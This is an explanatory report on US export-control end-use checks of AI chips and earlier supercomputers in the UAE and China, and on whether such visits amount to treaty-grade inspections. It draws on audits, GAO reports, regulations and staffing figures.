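# US export-control checks on AI data centers in the Gulf and whether they amount to inspection

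## What a US end-use check is and how it differs from a treaty inspection

In an end-use check, a US official visits a company abroad that has received, or wants to receive, goods under US export control. The official tries to establish that the company is what it claims to be and that the goods are, or will be, located and used as described in the export papers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the program. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The program predates the AI boom, but its importance in the Gulf today comes largely from the advanced chips used in AI data centers, above all in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

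An end-use check resembles an inspection under an arms-control treaty in that an official travels to a site and tries to account for equipment there. But a treaty obliges the inspected state to admit inspectors, while a BIS officer gets in because the company wants American goods and its government doesn't object.

### The export rules and the Gulf

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its *Part 734* applies the EAR to everything in the United States, all goods of US origin wherever they are, some foreign goods with American content, and some foreign goods that are the "direct product" of particular American technology or software. The last category matters for AI chips because factories outside the United States, chiefly in Taiwan, make most of them. The rules still apply after delivery. A shipment from one foreign country to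 another is a "reexport", and a change of user or use inside one country is an "in-country transfer". BIS therefore regulates the transfer when an Emirati company hands its servers to another firm in the same city.

Goods subject to the EAR do not always need a license. Whether they do depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, according to *Regional End Use Monitoring*, a slide presentation by Gonzales, BIS's export control officer in Frankfurt. To establish what the item is, exporters look it up on the Commerce Control List. AI chips and the servers that contain them ("advanced computing items") fall mainly under classifications 3A090 and 4A090, whose thresholds are based largely on total processing performance, the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power.

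A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The exporter applies through an online portal called SNAP-R, according to the National Law Review, and BIS may attach conditions that impose duties to report, keep up security measures or accept visits. A license exception is a standing permission in the EAR that lets an exporter send goods without applying if the shipment meets its terms. From 2024, the Data Center Validated End-User program (Data Center VEU) also let vetted foreign data centers receive chips without individual licenses.

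BIS first imposed controls on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022, targeting China, and extended them to the Gulf a year later. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Export Controls*, a guide for firms that trade with the UAE, describes the rules of October 17, 2023, which tightened controls on exports of these chips to China and "other countries of concern, including the United Arab Emirates". According to the guide, the rules are meant to counter China's fusion of military and civilian industry and its development of frontier AI that could improve weapons. The guide also describes a thriving transshipment and reexport business, most notably in Dubai. That business is an obvious reason to worry that chips declared for local use could be sent elsewhere.

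### Two checks and six words of statute

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) distinguishes its checks by timing. Its *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* defines a pre-license check as one that officers make before the Commerce Department takes final action on a license application, to test the good faith of the companies that would receive the goods. A post-shipment verification takes place after the goods ship and confirms their "lawful receipt and use", whether they were exported under a license, under a license exception, or without needing a license.

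In a check before shipment, an officer can judge only the buyer, the premises and the plausibility of the plan, because there are no chips to look at yet. A visit after delivery can establish whether the hardware is there, but only on the day of the visit.

Gonzales gives an example of the second kind. An American seller sent electronic integrated circuits, transistors and amplifiers to a company in the United Kingdom. The British company had put false information on its end-user statement, and the seller believed that the end user was in Britain. The sale required no license, so BIS would have had no application to review beforehand.

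Both checks rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the Secretary of Commerce to "conduct prelicense inspections and post-shipment verifications" (50 U.S.C. 4820(a)(7)). The paragraph contains only those words and sets no method, notice period or number of visits. The law it replaced, which was still in the U.S. Code (2017), referred to post-shipment verifications "of items licensed for export". The 2018 text omits that qualifier, so it also covers items shipped without a license.

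### A visit from selection to rating

The fullest public account of a check is in a critical audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). It examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, a period that ended seventeen days before BIS issued the October 2023 chip rules. The audit therefore did not cover AI chips, but the procedure it describes is the one BIS uses generally.

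A check begins in the United States with an export compliance specialist, who looks for risky shipments, buyers or destinations in shipping records, license records and intelligence reports. BIS issues a targeting strategy each year to guide which checks specialists choose. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists responsible for these checks and found that most did not know of the strategy or did not use it. One searched transactions up to 12 months old, another went back as far as five years, and none had made a risk assessment. They relied largely on manual searches and spreadsheets, a process that a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

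The auditors also calculated that BIS checks less than 1 percent of the items the United States exports each year. BIS objected that most American exports lie outside its jurisdiction and that many of the rest, such as farm goods, pose no security risk. The objection is fair, because the figure is a poor measure of how well BIS covers dangerous goods. But BIS also rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, so there is no better figure.

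Once a supervisor has approved the target, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The person who will make the visit then arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government. This person is usually an export control officer, a special agent of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who takes a limited appointment in the Foreign Commercial Service and works from a US mission abroad. BIS lists eleven such positions. The one at the consulate in Dubai covers trade controls in the UAE, Israel and Malta. Elsewhere, BIS relies on agents who fly in. These agents visit companies, judge whether the companies are suitable recipients, and liaise with host-government officials, according to BIS's *Sentinel Program* (2015).

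One reason a check may fail, according to Gonzales, is that host authorities refuse to schedule it in a timely manner. A government can therefore prevent a visit without forbidding it, and since 2022 BIS has set deadlines to deal with such delays.

Before the trip, the specialist tries to obtain the sale documents from the exporter: the license with its conditions, the export declaration, the air waybill or bill of lading, the invoice, and a product description, with pictures if possible. The officer asks the foreign company for similar documents, which Gonzales says include purchase orders with customer contacts, packing lists and the item's control classification. He describes these requests as routine and says they don't imply that BIS suspects the company. He says BIS evaluates the records of more than 2,000 shipments a year.

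On site, the officer compares the papers with what is there and checks whether the company can account for the items, is using them as it promised, and is keeping to the conditions of any license. The officer then writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. The specialist enters the result in BIS's case system within five days, and a supervisor decides the final rating. The table gives each rating's meaning, the follow-up that BIS's guidance calls for, and the number of checks in the group that the auditors studied.

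| Rating | Meaning | Follow-up | Checks, fiscal years 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The user complies fully with the license terms and US rules | None | 544 |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of unauthorized use, diversion or another violation | Internal watch list and an investigative lead | 38 |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Internal watch list and possible nomination to the Unverified List | 94 |

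BIS cited these figures in its own defense. It argued that the checks work, since almost 20 percent of them had ended in something other than a favorable rating. The split between the two bad ratings weakens that claim. In 94 of the 132 cases, the officer could not finish the check because the company did not cooperate, restricted access, could not be found, or could not account for the item. Such a result is a useful warning about a buyer, but it does not show where the goods went.

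Supervisors often rated checks with little evidence on file. Of the 157 checks that the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed, 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the case system. Specialists could produce documents for 79 of these on request, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the trip report. The auditors had picked every check with a bad rating and only 25 with a good one, so the share lacking evidence may be different among all checks. They also found that BIS had no written procedure covering a check from start to finish.

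### What follows a bad result

For a company waiting for a license, the most direct consequence is that BIS denies the application or examines it more strictly. The internal watch list flags the company for closer screening when it next appears in an application. An investigative lead can become an administrative or criminal case.

The Unverified List is the sanction designed for failed checks. BIS announced the list in June 2002 and issued the rule behind its present form in December 2013, to gain "increased visibility" into trade with parties whose good faith it could not confirm (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2013). Under *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, BIS may list a foreign party when it cannot complete a check for reasons outside US control. The rule gives three examples: the party cannot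 show what became of the goods, BIS cannot locate the party or confirm that it is genuine, or the host government does not cooperate. BIS therefore needs no proof of wrongdoing to list a company, and it can list a blameless one because its government did not cooperate.

A listed company loses the benefit of license exceptions. For goods that need no license, it must give each supplier a signed statement in which it promises to cooperate with end-use checks on any transaction from the previous five years. A company usually gets off the list by undergoing a successful check. If the host government prevents the check, BIS may accept other proof of good faith.

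The Entity List is harsher and has a different basis. BIS uses it for foreign parties whose activities it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and restricts exports to them unless it approves a license. When BIS put 13 Chinese companies on the Unverified List, Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS could move them to the Entity List if it failed to complete checks on them within 60 days. According to Gonzales, Emirati parties were among the 43 removals from the Unverified List in fiscal year 2022 and the more than 450 additions to the Entity List that year.

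Unfavorable checks do not always lead to follow-up. In the Russia and Belarus group, specialists had opened no lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. They had left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off the watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. The longest delay was 706 days. Nominations to the Unverified List, which are optional, were rarer. None of the 29 unverified checks in 2022 led to a listing, and 8 of the 65 in 2023 did. In one case, the officer recommended listing a company that had not answered BIS and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be, but nobody nominated it. BIS attributed the lapses to workload and staff turnover, and has agreed to tighten the follow-up.

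Outsiders see little of this. The confidentiality clause of section 4820 requires Commerce to withhold information from licensing and enforcement unless the Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. Congressional committees can obtain the information on request, and the clause does not allow Commerce to withhold it from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Because the two lists are public, outsiders sometimes learn of a failed check, but they normally do not learn of successful ones.

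### Why the visit depends on consent

Inside the United States, BIS agents have police powers. Under section 4820 they may carry firearms, search and seize goods, execute warrants and make arrests. Commerce can also subpoena people and records, and a federal district court can punish a refusal as contempt. An agent in Abu Dhabi can use none of these powers if a data center's operator refuses entry. International law bars a state from exercising police powers on another state's territory without that state's consent, and section 4820 authorizes investigations abroad only "consistent with applicable law".

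Section 734.11 of the EAR requires BIS officials abroad to act with due care and, "to the extent possible", in keeping with the host nation's laws. They must also coordinate with other US agencies and respect US international agreements. The phrase "to the extent possible" gives BIS some latitude under American law but no right under Emirati law. Under section 734.12, a company that complies with the EAR must still obey the law of its own country, which in the UAE includes a separate system of trade permits.

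BIS claims some authority over the foreign company. Gonzales cites a rule under which foreign recipients "shall produce all records required to be kept" when a BIS official asks, and he describes the duty to report what became of the goods as a condition of receiving them. Neither duty gives BIS a right to enter a building. A license condition can go further and oblige the company to accept visits. Even then, if the company refuses entry, the remedy is to treat it as in breach and cut it off from US exports.

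The real penalty for refusing a check is the loss of future supply, and its force depends on the buyer. A data-center operator that plans to buy each new generation of chips has much more to lose by turning an officer away than a trading company that has already resold its only shipment. BIS can stop the next delivery, but it has no means of its own to recover the last one. A host government that blocks checks risks its companies' access to American technology. That can be a strong reason to cooperate, but cooperation remains a matter of policy, which the government can reconsider whenever relations change.

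### Six questions that separate a check from an inspection

A treaty-grade inspection takes place under a binding agreement that sets in advance who may go where, what the inspected side must declare, which methods are allowed, how secrets are protected and what happens after a violation. Nuclear and chemical inspections are the familiar models. Six questions help show how far a given visit is from that standard.

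1. Is there a binding right of access? For an ordinary end-use check there is none against the host state. The company may have accepted visits in a license condition, and the power in section 4820 is a grant from Congress to an American official, to which no other country is a party.

2. Is there a declaration to check against? The officer has the papers of particular transactions. A treaty declaration would cover everything relevant that the state or site holds. Without one, an officer can find every server from one shipment in its place and learn nothing about servers that reached the building by another route.

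3. Can the inspector choose the place and the time? BIS chooses the target freely. The date is a matter for negotiation with the host, and the notice gives a dishonest company time to prepare.

4. Is there a suitable technical method? It has to show that the goods are the right ones, that they are all there, and that their use is the permitted one, without exposing secrets that the site is entitled to keep. With a machine tool, looking at it may go a long way. The use of a chip is a matter of computation, which nobody can see by walking past the rack.

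5. Do both sides accept the inspector? The export control officer is a US law-enforcement agent whom the host tolerates as a member of a consular mission. The officer's own agency assigns the rating, and the host government has no formal part in it.

6. Is there an agreed procedure for violations? The United States alone decides whether a company has failed and what follows. A company on the Unverified List can petition BIS, where the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement gives the final decision. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most of what Commerce does under it from the ordinary federal statute on judicial review of agency action.

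## Supercomputer visits and transit checks in Dubai, 1998 to 2021

The United States began systematic visits to computers abroad in 1998, after Congress ordered the Commerce Department to check every fast American computer sent to a list of countries that included the UAE. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which followed the program, concluded that a visit could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it. In Dubai, American officials also had to deal with trading companies that might buy American goods and pass them on to Iran. Most of the public evidence of their checks there concerns that trade.

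### Why Congress ordered the visits

In the 1990s, American export rules ranked computers by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 the rules also sorted countries into four tiers of rising concern. Tier 3 contained 50 countries that raised military or proliferation concerns for the US government, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). Exports to military buyers in tier 3 required a license for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and exports to civilian buyers required one above 7,000. Between those figures, exporters decided for themselves whether a customer was civilian.

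Some computers reached military laboratories anyway. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) says that Russia reportedly evaded the license rules to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons research site. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing center. In another case, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a license to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. That computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

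Such reports prompted Congress to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on November 18, 1997, required exporters to notify Commerce before shipping a computer of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Five agencies then had ten days to object, and a single objection meant the exporter needed a license.

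Section 1213 of the act required Commerce to verify, after delivery, "each digital computer" above 2,000 MTOPS exported to tier 3, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Post-shipment Verification of Export of High Performance Computers*. Commerce also had to send Congress an annual list of these exports, with the intended user and use, the result of each check and a detailed explanation for any check it had not made. For ordinary goods, by contrast, BIS chooses which shipments to check.

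Officials relied on reports from the sellers to find the machines. In February 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration, the forerunner of BIS, issued a rule, *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998), that gave exporters 30 days after shipment to file the user's name and address, the air waybill or bill of lading number, and the model or serial numbers. These reports were closer to a treaty declaration than to the paperwork for an ordinary check, because they covered every American export above a fixed speed. But they came from the sellers rather than from the country where the computers were located, and they left out machines from other suppliers.

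### The first year's visits

American companies reported 390 such exports in the law's first year, and officials visited 104 of the machines, about 27 percent. The UAE, a tier 3 country, received 20 of the computers, the fifth-largest number, and officials visited 11 of them. The table gives GAO's figures, with the smaller destinations grouped.

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed | Visits not completed |
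|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 190 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 40 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| India | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Other countries | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 286 |

China accounts for most of the shortfall. It refused all visits until June 1998, citing its sovereignty, and then accepted them on narrow terms, which Johnson (2000) listed in *Export Controls*, his Senate testimony for GAO. China treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that one of its own ministries carry out any check, and let US officials attend only if it invited them. It allowed no checks once a computer had been in the country for six months. Commerce considered it futile to seek visits to machines that had arrived before the arrangement or without the required Chinese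 end-user certificate.

Officials had visited about half of the computers outside China, and the UAE's share was close to that average. Commerce did not indicate that the Emirati government had obstructed visits, and Commerce planned to make seven of the nine remaining visits the following year. The share was much lower in the rest of the Gulf, where officials had made two visits for 12 computers.

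The review before shipment also turned up few problems with the UAE. Exporters gave notice of 29 proposed sales there between February 1998 and March 1999, and no agency objected to any. For India, agencies objected to 21 of 39. Most objections were based on the buyer's suspected ties to military or weapons work. Checking for such ties is more likely to flag a research institute with a known sponsor than an unknown trader who intends to resell the machine.

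Commerce told Congress that all 104 completed checks were favorable, so the 11 in the UAE were too. A favorable result meant that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the license or license exception. The results were all favorable partly because Commerce left out a check that was still open. That check had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user in violation of US rules. GAO did not name the country involved.

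The discovery shows that the visits could effectively check whether a large computer with a serial number is at its declared address. If it is gone, the distributor has to explain where it went.

### Location and use

Establishing what a computer was doing was much harder. Under Commerce's guidelines, officials had to compare the use with the stated purpose and look for signs of a military owner or of work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They also had to ask who had remote access to the machine and why, and judge whether security at the site seemed too strict for a commercial facility. A good official might learn a lot from such questions, but an owner with something to hide could prepare the answers, and a remote user might never visit the site.

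Johnson told senators that the visits helped to detect and deter the physical diversion of computers but, as traditionally conducted, "do not verify computer end use". Department of Energy officials had told GAO that an owner could easily conceal how a computer was being used. Inspectors could check its use, for example by reviewing data inside the machine, but this would be costly and intrusive and would require expert analysis. GAO therefore objected to the method of the visits, and the alternative needed far more access than an owner had agreed to give.

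It was also somewhat unclear what officials should look for. According to Johnson, the executive branch had never clearly set out which military uses of computers it wanted to prevent, or how countries of concern would benefit from particular levels of performance. Counting fast machines could also miss a powerful system, because a buyer could build one by linking many slower machines, none of which needed a license. A visit to the one declared computer would not reveal such a cluster elsewhere.

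The agents who made the visits were more confident. In a survey for GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), about two-thirds of respondents said they found it easy to assess whether users of digital computers were complying with license conditions. This contradicts the testimony less directly than it seems to, because some conditions, such as a ban on connecting a machine to a wide-area network, concern its setup more than the calculations it performs. Over three-quarters of respondents also said they had received no training in electronics, telecommunications or information security.

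GAO reviewed 428 checks on dual-use goods of all kinds from fiscal years 2000 to 2002. None took place in the UAE, which was not on GAO's list of "countries of concern", but the agency that ran them also ran the checks in the UAE. Agents rated 62 of the 428 favorable without seeing the goods. They made 104 visits to the importer's office instead of the final user's, and rated more than half of those favorable as well. Of the 25 companies GAO approached in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, only five had a copy of the license conditions they were supposed to follow.

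Commerce replied that GAO had overestimated the visits' role in enforcing license conditions. GAO kept its position because Commerce's own guidance described the visits as the first line of defense against illegal transfers after export.

The best evidence that officials could verify use comes from semiconductor manufacturing tools rather than computers. In February 2003, engineers from the Defense and Commerce departments spent a day learning about a set of these tools, then examined them in China and determined that the company had complied with its license. License conditions may limit the size of the circuit features such tools produce, which an engineer can examine, whereas a general-purpose computer leaves much less physical evidence of its past work.

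### How the requirement shrank

Congress relaxed the rule in October 1999, less than two years after passing it. Section 1407(c) of the defense act for fiscal 2000 tied the threshold for visits to the threshold for advance notification, which the president could raise after reporting to Congress. The notification threshold rose from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS early in 2000 and to 12,500 that August. By 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for post-shipment reports only on computers above 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original limit.

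The main reason was that ordinary computers were improving so quickly. In a 1999 Federal Register rule, the Clinton administration judged that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS had become "uncontrollable" because they were so widely available. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so if Congress had kept the limit at 2,000, Commerce would have had to send officials to inspect office PCs.

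Commerce also complained that the visits took agents away from other investigations and would soon become impossible to complete. GAO considered neither point proven, because Commerce could not name a case in which the supercomputer visits had prevented another check and offered no analysis of when the workload would become unmanageable. But by January 2002, a Commerce official put the backlog at about 700 visits, some of them to machines no longer advanced enough to fall under export controls.

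In his 1999 report to Congress, the president conceded that the computers newly freed from controls had important military uses, including aircraft design and antisubmarine warfare, and would have needed controls had they been less common. The administration had freed them because it had decided that it could not control them. Johnson also objected that officials had based the new limits on processors that manufacturers expected to mass-produce, not on actual sales.

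The requirement remained in law. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1998 provisions. In 2006, the export rules replaced MTOPS with a new measure of speed called adjusted peak performance, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*. The eCFR's *High performance computers*, in the version dated July 20, 2026, still requires exporters to file post-shipment reports for tier 3 countries. The tier 3 list that the Bureau of Industry and Security had online in May 2024 still included the UAE. This reporting duty does not establish that officials still visit the machines.

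### An American officer in a transit port

Dubai was among the first places where Commerce stationed an enforcement officer abroad. By January 2004, Commerce had such officers, then called attachés, in only two countries, China and the UAE, and was preparing to add posts in Hong Kong, India and Russia. It told GAO that it had also made the UAE, Hong Kong, Russia, India and Israel priorities for future checks.

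The Dubai office grew, and in 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security described it as responsible for a region that included the UAE, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Djibouti. Besides visiting companies, the officer worked with host governments on export controls and answered exporters' questions. A resident officer can learn which addresses are genuine and whom to call at a ministry, which is difficult for an agent on a two-week trip through several countries. But an officer covering such a large region has limited time for any one building.

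The main worry about the UAE was that goods sold there would go on to Iran. In 2007, BIS proposed a special country group for places where goods were diverted, and the UAE enacted an export-control law the same year. The UAE may have been responding to American pressure, but the timing alone does not establish this.

The usefulness of an Emirati control system to an American officer depends on which goods it covers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's undated *United Arab Emirates Export Control Information*, the UAE's written rules require authorization to import or export anything on the control lists of four international groups, including in the free trade zones. Together, the lists cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological technology, as well as conventional arms and other dual-use goods. For goods in transit, however, the UAE requires consent only if they are on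 the nuclear list.

The UAE used fewer permits than that description suggests. As of 2020, only armored vehicles and some of their parts, certain chemicals, and nuclear-related goods needed an import permit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *United Arab Emirates Import Rules and "Red Flag" Indicators*. BIS advised American exporters to ask customers for a copy of any permit the UAE required and to treat a refusal as a warning sign. That advice helped little with an ordinary commercial computer, because the customer would have had no import permit to show. China's end-user certificate, despite its limits, at least gave American officials a government document that linked a particular machine to a user.

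### The traders on the Unverified List

The Unverified List is the clearest public evidence of failed checks in the UAE. In November 2008, 16 of its 37 entries were in the UAE, more than in any other place. Hong Kong was second with nine. As today, an entry meant that the Bureau of Industry and Security had been unable to carry out a check, not that the company had broken the law. The list omits successful checks, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

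Most of the 16 were in Dubai, with a few in neighboring Sharjah. Judging by their names, they included general traders, suppliers of factory and medical equipment, and a tourism and cargo business. None had a name that suggested a computing center. Two, Bazar Trading Co. and Part Tech Co., shared a last known address, a suite in a Dubai tower. For three others, the list gave only a post office box. A box number is a normal postal address in the UAE, so it proves little by itself, but an officer cannot inspect goods there.

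In 2008, a listing raised a "red flag", which warned an American exporter to look more closely at a sale. Today's stricter consequences date from the rule of December 2013.

The advice that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives exporters shows what officials in Dubai expected to find. BIS tells sellers to look up the buyer's address and be suspicious if a supposed factory turns out to be an office block or a freight forwarder. It also tells them to check that the company paying for the goods is the one buying them, and to ask for its UAE business license. It advises a closer look at buyers who claim to deal in aircraft parts but know little about aircraft, and at those whose emails or phone calls come from Iran. If a customer learns that the seller does not ship to Iran and then asks for delivery to a company in the UAE, BIS considers it likely that the goods will end up in Iran.

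These tests all concern the buyer's identity or the goods' next destination. They suit a trade in which the typical offender is a front company that takes delivery and sends the goods on, because a false address or an empty storeroom is strong evidence against such a company. A large data center would pass most of them easily because it has a real address, a valid business license, staff who know the equipment, and racks of servers that an officer can count. The tests do not show whether its customers are using those servers for a prohibited purpose, and GAO's auditors had found that the supercomputer visits could not determine this either.

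## Checking AI chips abroad since 2022: consent, staffing and what a visit can detect

Once the US controls on advanced AI chips covered the UAE, selling these chips to an Emirati data center generally required a license, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could send an officer to visit the buyer before deciding whether to grant one. The officer still needed the host government's cooperation, and a server hall is much harder to check than a crate of electronics.

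### From China to the Gulf

Some companies complained that the chip rule of October 7, 2022, had given them too little time to prepare. When it revised the rule a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

The revised rule took effect on November 17, 2023. It extended the license requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including the UAE, unless they also belonged to A:5 or A:6. BIS meant sales there to continue, since it adopted a presumption of approval for most of the new destinations. The presumption did not apply to buyers that had their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country, a group that includes China.

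That exception made the buyer's ownership as important as its address for an officer in Dubai. An officer can ask for the company registers and shareholder agreements that show who owns the buyer, but cannot confirm them by looking around a building.

BIS's own staff learned of the changes informally. The specialists who choose which shipments to check received updates to the controls, including the October 2022 chip rule, by email, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General.

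### China's terms for a visit

China is the best-documented example of a host government that decides when checks happen. Since 1998 it had let American officials see supercomputers only when its own ministry invited them. BIS also complained that China cooperated poorly over licensed goods in general, according to FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*.

On April 21, 2004, the US and China announced an "end-use visit understanding" between the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce. The US summary of that day's trade talks, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), describes agreed procedures for conducting visits and for consulting when other problems arise. In return, China could expect to buy more American high technology. The summary mentions no notice period, minimum number of visits or penalty for refusing a visit.

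The two governments set out the understanding in an exchange of letters, according to a 2006 press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In it, they called full implementation of the understanding "essential" to high-technology trade, which suggests that they had not yet achieved it. BIS's own check programs in China and Hong Kong also needed improvement, according to a Defense Department summary of the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened*.

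Years later, visits were still short. Nikakhtar, a former BIS official turned trade lawyer, said that China's Ministry of Commerce had routinely "constrained" the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). An officer can find a single machine tool in that time, but counting the chips in a large data center would take considerably longer.

### Sixty days, then sixty more

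On the day BIS issued the first chip controls, Matthew Axelrod, its head of export enforcement, issued a memorandum, "Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks", that set deadlines for governments that block checks. If a host government prevents a check on a company for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List, according to an analysis on JD Supra. If BIS still can't make the check within another 60 days, it starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began on the day of the memorandum, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, so it ended on December 6, 2022.

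The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also had to change its grounds for putting companies on the Entity List, which it did in *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022). It added a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" to the circumstances that can justify a listing, and acknowledged that such circumstances may be outside the company's control. BIS reasoned that if it cannot visit a company, it cannot rule out that the company is diverting goods.

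A committee drawn from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies are on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list even after that company's government has started to cooperate.

The same rule added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List, including several universities and research institutes and Yangtze Memory Technologies, a chipmaker that some US lawmakers wanted on the Entity List. BIS also removed nine Chinese organizations from the Unverified List because it had verified them, which showed companies that a completed visit could get them off the list.

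Checks in China then became much more frequent. The table is based on figures from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which covers China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Post-shipment verifications | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Exports for each verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 million | about 18,600 |
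| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 million | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 million | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 million | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 million | about 10,300 |

Fiscal year 2023 began six days before Axelrod's memorandum, and the number of verifications almost quadrupled that year. The timing suggests that the threat worked, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions early in 2023, which would have made visits easier anyway. The number fell in 2024 but was still about twice the 2020 level. These figures do not show whether China gave officers more time or better access during visits.

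The auditors found 99 of the 642 verifications still open in BIS's case system. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and the other 76 had missed BIS's deadlines for closing them. Specialists are supposed to submit a favorable result within 10 days and an unfavorable one within five. BIS gave China 60 days to allow a visit, but half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, including eight for at least two.

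The auditors blamed weak supervision at BIS rather than Chinese obstruction. The case system could not alert anyone to an overdue check, and managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. In 13 cases, specialists had not added Chinese parties with bad results to the internal watch list, and in five cases they had not opened an investigation. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations for closer monitoring.

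The 2022 policy applies to every host government, including the UAE's.

### How many checks and how many officers

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and 54 were pre-license checks. Export control officers made about 88 percent of the checks.

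BIS recorded 2,988 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 combined, just under 1,500 a year. In 2024, export control officers made more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to the findings of a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki.

BIS makes few pre-license checks relative to the number of license applications it considers. It processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for each pre-license check in the fiscal year. BIS may well visit a larger share of AI chip buyers, but its figures cover all kinds of dual-use goods and it did not break them down. It also did not report how many AI chips were exported, so the share that an officer has seen cannot be calculated from these figures.

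US prosecutors accuse three men of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China. At an illustrative price of $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that sum would buy about 8,300 servers containing roughly 67,000 chips. By contrast, the 23 verifications that BIS never carried out in China and Hong Kong involved goods worth $1.75 million in total, or about $76,000 per check, much less than the assumed price of one server.

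Dividing the number of checks by the number of chips would be misleading, because one visit can cover thousands of chips in one building. There are relatively few AI data centers to visit, but each visit takes far more work.

BIS has few people to do that work. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in 10 locations abroad, and two special agents traveled from the United States to cover other countries. In June 2025, the head of BIS wanted to increase the number of officers from 12 to 30, Axios (2025) reported. A year later, the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas and was asking Congress to pay for 65, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony by Kessler (2026), the under secretary in charge of BIS. The table combines his figures with the agency-wide budget that Mondaq reported.

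| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The officers' workload abroad supports his account. If about a dozen officers made the roughly 1,600 checks in 2025, each averaged more than 130, or two to three a week. An officer might keep up that pace visiting trading companies, but not counting the contents of data centers.

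More money for BIS doesn't necessarily mean more checks on chips. The agency's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO. About 60 percent of the new money came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent that money mainly on controls against Russia and on a new office for the security of communications technology. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term staffing plan.

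The kind of staff also matters. Kessler asked for $11.7 million and 38 positions to add engineers and other technical experts. They would work in the agency's licensing branch and support both enforcement and licensing. BIS could also send some of them on visits, but they would need to study the equipment beforehand, as the engineers did before examining chipmaking tools in China in 2003.

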